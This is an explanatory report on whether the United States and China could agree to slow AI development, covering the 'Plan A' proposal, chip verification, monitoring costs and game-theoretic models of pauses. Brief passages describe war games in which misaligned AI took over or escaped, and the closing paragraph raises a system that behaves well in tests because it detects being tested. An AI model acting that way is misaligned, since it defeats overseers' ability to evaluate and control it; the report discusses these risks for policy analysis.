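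Sceptics argue that talks let both governments look responsible while they race. The Soviet Union gained a reputation for restraint by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built more biological weapons. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but value AI competition so highly that it is very hard for them to take aggressive action together.

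Game theory partly supports the sceptics. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a country that races gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races too. Even a government that secretly plans to race therefore wants its rival to believe that both will hold back. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to cooperate in such a game proves nothing, because honest and dishonest players would both make it.

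People don't always behave as Aumann's argument predicts. The economist Gary Charness tested it in a laboratory experiment published in 2000, and players who could send a message before choosing usually cooperated. But they were playing for small sums, and a government that wrongly trusted a rival's message about superintelligence might not get another chance.

Talks would be better evidence of trust if they required each government to do something it would rather avoid. Each could tell the other about an embarrassing incident, for example, or let foreign scientists see the results of a failed safety test. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they specify which incidents each side must report and who will answer the call, the channel will at least involve commitments that either country could break.

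## What would an agreement to slow AI need in order to hold?

For an agreement to hold, each country must be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond, using checks whose burdens it is willing to accept. Within a few years, inspectors could probably learn to monitor the large data centres that do most of the world's AI work, but research that needs only a handful of chips is much harder to find. The longer a pause lasts, the less time a country may have to respond to cheating.

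### A deal in 2029, a pause in 2035

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out one of the most detailed proposals, called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and let AI improve under limits that they raise together. They pause in 2035, when AI systems match the best human experts in every field, and resume in 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict it. The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo.

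The deal has four principles. Nobody may let AI take over AI research and set off a runaway acceleration. Companies publish how they train their models, but not the models or their customers' conversations. Companies in other countries are allowed to catch up. If the deal collapses, the rivals can destroy any computing power built since it began.

Each side gives something up. The United States loses its lead in research secrets but keeps its lead in computing power. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders would refuse such a deal today, because they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to reconsider if they come to fear the technology or realise they won't catch up.

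In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says the pause has to end because treaties break down, a hidden project might eventually succeed, and better technology could one day let a university laboratory train a dangerous system. Kokotajlo would extend the pause if nobody knew how to control a superintelligence by 2040. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the countries adopted Plan A.

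His group has run about 100 war games, and in around ten of them the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A. Those ten went better on average. But in roughly two games the players limited computing power without checking how companies used it. Safety research made little progress, a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. These games start after the hardest step, getting two rivals to want a deal, but they suggest that limiting computing power without checking its use can waste the extra time.

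### Which chips exist, and what are they doing?

Inspectors would have to find nearly all of the world's AI chips and check that the chips in declared data centres were used only in ways the agreement allowed.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because only a few factories can make them. Under Plan A, these factories would sell only to licensed customers, with inspectors from both countries watching. For existing chips, inspectors would start with the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries would then move the chips to data centres that the other could audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, which could start immediately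 if governments let them in, or the chips could report their own location, which takes more technical work.

The 98.5% figure looks optimistic for China, because smugglers have brought in perhaps a third of the country's computing power and sales records won't show where those chips ended up. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know either. If so, the government could want a deal and tell the truth about its chips, but still be unable to prove it. He would therefore either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them.

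Checking what the chips are doing raises the same conflict between openness and security that has sunk other arms control proposals. Companies won't let a rival's inspectors read their code and customer data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. Devices on the cables into and out of a data centre would compute a digital fingerprint of all the data that passes, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would keep only the fingerprints, and the data would stay with the company.

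Later, the inspectors could pick records at random and ask the company to produce them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the next step, in which a secure facility examines the records and reports only what both sides have agreed it may reveal. If 1% of the records showed a violation, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that equipment to monitor the traffic inside a data centre would add only 0.2–1.5% to its upfront cost. But nobody has run such a system between hostile governments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to develop and install the hardware. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years,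 though he isn't a neutral judge, because he has recommended grants to organisations building it. On either estimate, governments that wanted a deal in 2029 would need to start soon.

Some chips would stay hidden. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project of that size would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that if a small hidden project could build a superintelligence in two years, the biggest companies could do it in months, so anyone who believes this should fear the present race even more. That is a good argument for making a deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would last.

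### Research that needs only a few chips

An agreement that limited only chips would become weaker each year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check a limit on the research itself. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

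Two facts make the problem more manageable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big data centre to find out which are useful. Few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance the frontier of AI research.

Scher lists 28 ways to watch or discourage them. Some have worked in other fields. American nuclear regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI companies could host inspectors too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Other ideas are less proven. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, but no member has done so. AI systems could screen a company's code for banned research and report only violations, if both sides trusted the AI.

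Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The figure also applies only if people do the work. Once AI systems can do AI research, a government could run copies of them in secret, with no scientists to interview or recruit as whistleblowers.

Plan A instead mostly makes research public, so that outsiders can spot dangerous work. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that this would help somebody discover a way to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted governments to ban researchers from sharing such ideas. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that a ban on sharing would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Secrecy would keep such a method from terrorists, but another participant pointed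 out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew it, each could use it without the other noticing.

### When it becomes too late to stop

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 400 in five years at the slow rate. At the fast rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years, and inspectors would be unlikely to find them.

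It is also much harder to contain a dangerous model than to stop developers from training it. They may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train the model, but only a few to run it. Even if they promised to delete it, rivals could not be sure that every copy was gone.

Barnett sorts the ways of losing control over AI development by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could decide to accept inspections they had refused, or curb the influence of AI companies. Recovering chips that have spread around the world would be difficult, and undoing a discovery or the creation of a dangerous model would almost never be possible. Since nobody knows when the loss of control would become irreversible, he recommends preserving the ability to control AI development while that is still easy.

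This reasoning is useful even to someone who doesn't want a pause today, because a register of chips costs little and doesn't slow anyone down. It also counts against Plan A. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous one, and the expert-level systems of 2035 would easily meet that definition. Kokotajlo is betting that people can control such systems and use them to solve the remaining safety problems. If he is wrong, the pause would begin too late to work.

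Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit large training runs and dangerous research but leave today's safe applications available.

### Why agreements "have a clock"

Even if both countries keep their promises, time may work against them. Gan extends the model of a leader and a follower six months behind to an agreement in which both pause for 36 months and continue their safety research. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race. A mutual pause lowers it to 27% if it lasts 12 months and 7% if it lasts 24, provided that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance is still 79% with a 24-month pause.

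To find out whether the countries would keep such an agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value. The first number in each cell is the leader's:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, the leader might discover the follower's cheating in time to restart its own programme. The follower gets 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if it is discovered and both countries race. Successful cheating therefore gains it 0.7, while discovery lowers its payoff from cheating by 2.2, so a 32% chance of discovery (0.7/2.2) is enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

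The leader has to make the discovery within its response window, the time before the follower catches up. If the window is 12 months, fairly weak monitoring gives a 32% chance of doing so. Keeping that chance in a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. In Gan's example, spending 1.5 gives a 32% chance of discovery within 6.89 months, the critical window. If the follower can catch up faster than that, the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

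The time available to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has more chips than it had on the first day, so it can catch up faster with the leader, whose AI has not advanced.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
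| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | Less than nothing |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then an agreement can hold, though mutual racing remains possible too if each country expects the other to cheat. Changes to the agreement or to the technology move the date:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
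|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes restraint safer, and therefore more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement doesn't fail at month 31.8, because so little of the 36 months remains after that point that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

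### Two countries that are nearly equal

The closer the rivals are, the less time each has to respond. In the version of the model that better fits China's share of computing power, the follower catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would let it last for more than a year.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the normal cost of monitoring. If the two are also equal in capability, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is useless. The agreement still couldn't start if a country needed a six-month lead to win, but it could last until month 12.4 if the country needed a 12-month lead.

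### How much do these dates mean?

Gan chose most of the model's inputs, including the values the countries place on survival and on controlling the technology, the cost of monitoring, the leader's fixed 12-month window in the main example, and the chances of catastrophe that governments believe in, which are 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. If governments instead believed the much higher risk that the model itself gives for a race, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than race against it. The leader's threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made racing less deadly, so the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

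Gan also assumes that a follower wins by overtaking the paused leader. But in the main example, a follower that cheated for all 36 months would overtake the leader only temporarily, and the leader would still finish first. If winning means finishing first, the agreement has much less cheating to deter.

However, a 32% chance of discovery is a low standard, because a cheater would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted to cut the cheater's chance of success to 10% would need more than three times as much monitoring as either country is willing to buy. The dates are therefore useless as forecasts, but the factors that move them suggest that negotiators should care most about cheap monitoring, a fast response and slower growth in computing power.

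Data-centre inspections could help with all of this, because they would limit the computing power a cheater could secretly use. Suppose inspectors watched 98.5% of the follower's chips and the follower cheated with the rest. Research speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of computing power, so the hidden project would do its own research at about 12% of the country's normal speed. The simple formula used earlier for a paused leader then gives a catch-up time of 26 months instead of 12. Publishing the leader's research, as Plan A requires, would undo some of that delay.

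A country could also throw the inspectors out and use all of its chips openly. Its rival would know at once, but might have very little time to respond. Kokotajlo suggests that if building a superintelligence would take a year with the data centres of 2029, it might take only a month with those of 2033.

Plan A proposes to make the agreement hold by ensuring that each rival could destroy the other's new data centres. New Chinese chips might stop working without regular codes from the United States, and new American chips without codes from China. Or each country could build where its rival can easily reach, with American data centres in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. The researcher Tom Davidson would rather stop building data centres and let algorithms improve, because new data centres would take a long time to build if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo calls that a reasonable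 alternative but notes that countries can't forget an algorithm the way they can destroy chips. Extra computing power might also make it possible to use safer but less efficient methods.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Rivals might restrain each other without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major powers are already roughly in this position because AI projects are easy to damage. It recommends that governments make the threat clearer and build data centres far from cities.

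The threat of sabotage has an advantage over a treaty, since it requires neither trust nor a signature. But a state has to detect a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a breakthrough in algorithms, and researchers can spread their work over many sites. A state that misses or misreads the signs might act too late or attack a harmless project. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger because a missile launch is a distinct event, whereas AI improves gradually and states have not agreed how much progress would justify an attack.

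The other worry is escalation. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, just outside Washington. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese missiles aimed at them could easily start a world war, so he would rather use codes and foreign sites. A quiet cyberattack is less dangerous, but it may delay a project by only a few weeks and lead the victim to protect itself better.

The threat to destroy a rival's chips may not be believable either. Davidson points out that a state that did this should expect to lose its own chips, and with them a large part of its economy. A cheater might bet that nobody would accept those losses. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He wants the losses to be high so that states don't destroy data centres over a tariff, and argues that they would still do it if they expected to lose their independence. Deterrence therefore works badly against projects that are probably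 safe but might be disastrous, and such projects are likely to be common. Inspections would reduce this problem by showing each side what the other was doing, so sabotage makes more sense as the penalty in a treaty than as a substitute for one.

### Would politics let it last?

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. Plan A's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Plan A needs 11 years, from the deal in 2029 to the restart in 2040, and at least two American presidential elections fall in that period.

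Kokotajlo replies that governments' views can change very fast. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies within months of the German invasion in 1941. He also points out that the Trump administration once opposed all AI regulation, then intervened to stop the deployment of an Anthropic model. In the war games, leaders often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a system had escaped. These examples show that a deal could come suddenly, but not that it would survive the next election. In the failed games, the players who lifted the limits represented a new administration.

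Kokotajlo now thinks the plan should have started with American rules, followed by an invitation to China. For example, the rules could require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research, down from perhaps half today. He guesses this would slow progress by 25–50%, and Gan's square-root formula gives 37%. Such a rule would also show China that the United States was willing to give something up, which the talks of 2026 have not done.

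### Other countries, and the benefits of AI

An agreement between two countries doesn't bind the rest. Taiwan makes most of the chips, and other states could buy them and start their own programmes. Plan A would bring in every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip industry, and offer them access to AI and a share of the wealth in return. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough if a few countries refused, but that too many untracked chips in those countries could make the limits unworkable. Countries that saw a ban coming might also stockpile chips, which is another reason to start counting them early.

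It is also doubtful that Canada or Mongolia would accept data centres that a foreign power might one day seize. Kokotajlo answers that some country would, because hosting them brings money and influence. But that influence would make the two rivals' agreement depend on a third government.

Delay would also mean that people die of diseases that a more advanced AI might have cured, and Jones's calculations suggest that longer lives could justify accepting a considerable risk. Semafor reports that supporters of faster development have already criticised Plan A, and quotes Kokotajlo's reply that "We're not exactly de-growthers". In his scenario, the economy doubles every year while AI stays at the level of human experts. If that is even roughly right, a pause at that level would give up little that people would notice. But the growth figures are as speculative as the rest of the scenario, and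 a pause at today's level would give up much more.

### Who would hold the power?

Regulating chips does not seem to require a world dictatorship, though some critics fear that only one could enforce limits on AI. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would mainly require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Governments regulate many ordinary industries this way. Each country would control its own companies and the others would check the results, without a global regulator.

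The objection is stronger for limits on research. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations. A government could use the same tools against scientists it disliked, and in a country with weak courts, little would stop it. An agreement needs these tools less if it relies more on controlling chips.

Even without a global regulator, the American and Chinese governments would gain a lot of power, because they would decide which systems were safe enough to build. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A makes dictatorship less likely, since no company or leader could build a far superior AI in secret, and the public could see what values developers were training into their systems. But public knowledge doesn't stop a leader who controls the courts and the army. In one of his group's games, people had solved how to control AI, and the American president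 used AI to become a dictator and divide the world with Xi Jinping.

Kokotajlo's greatest fear is that regulators could approve a system that turns out to be dangerous, even with the treaty in force and every inspector doing the job properly. Publishing the research would let rival companies and independent scientists challenge the decision, and slower progress would give them more time. Neither would help if a system behaved well in every test because it could detect that it was being tested.
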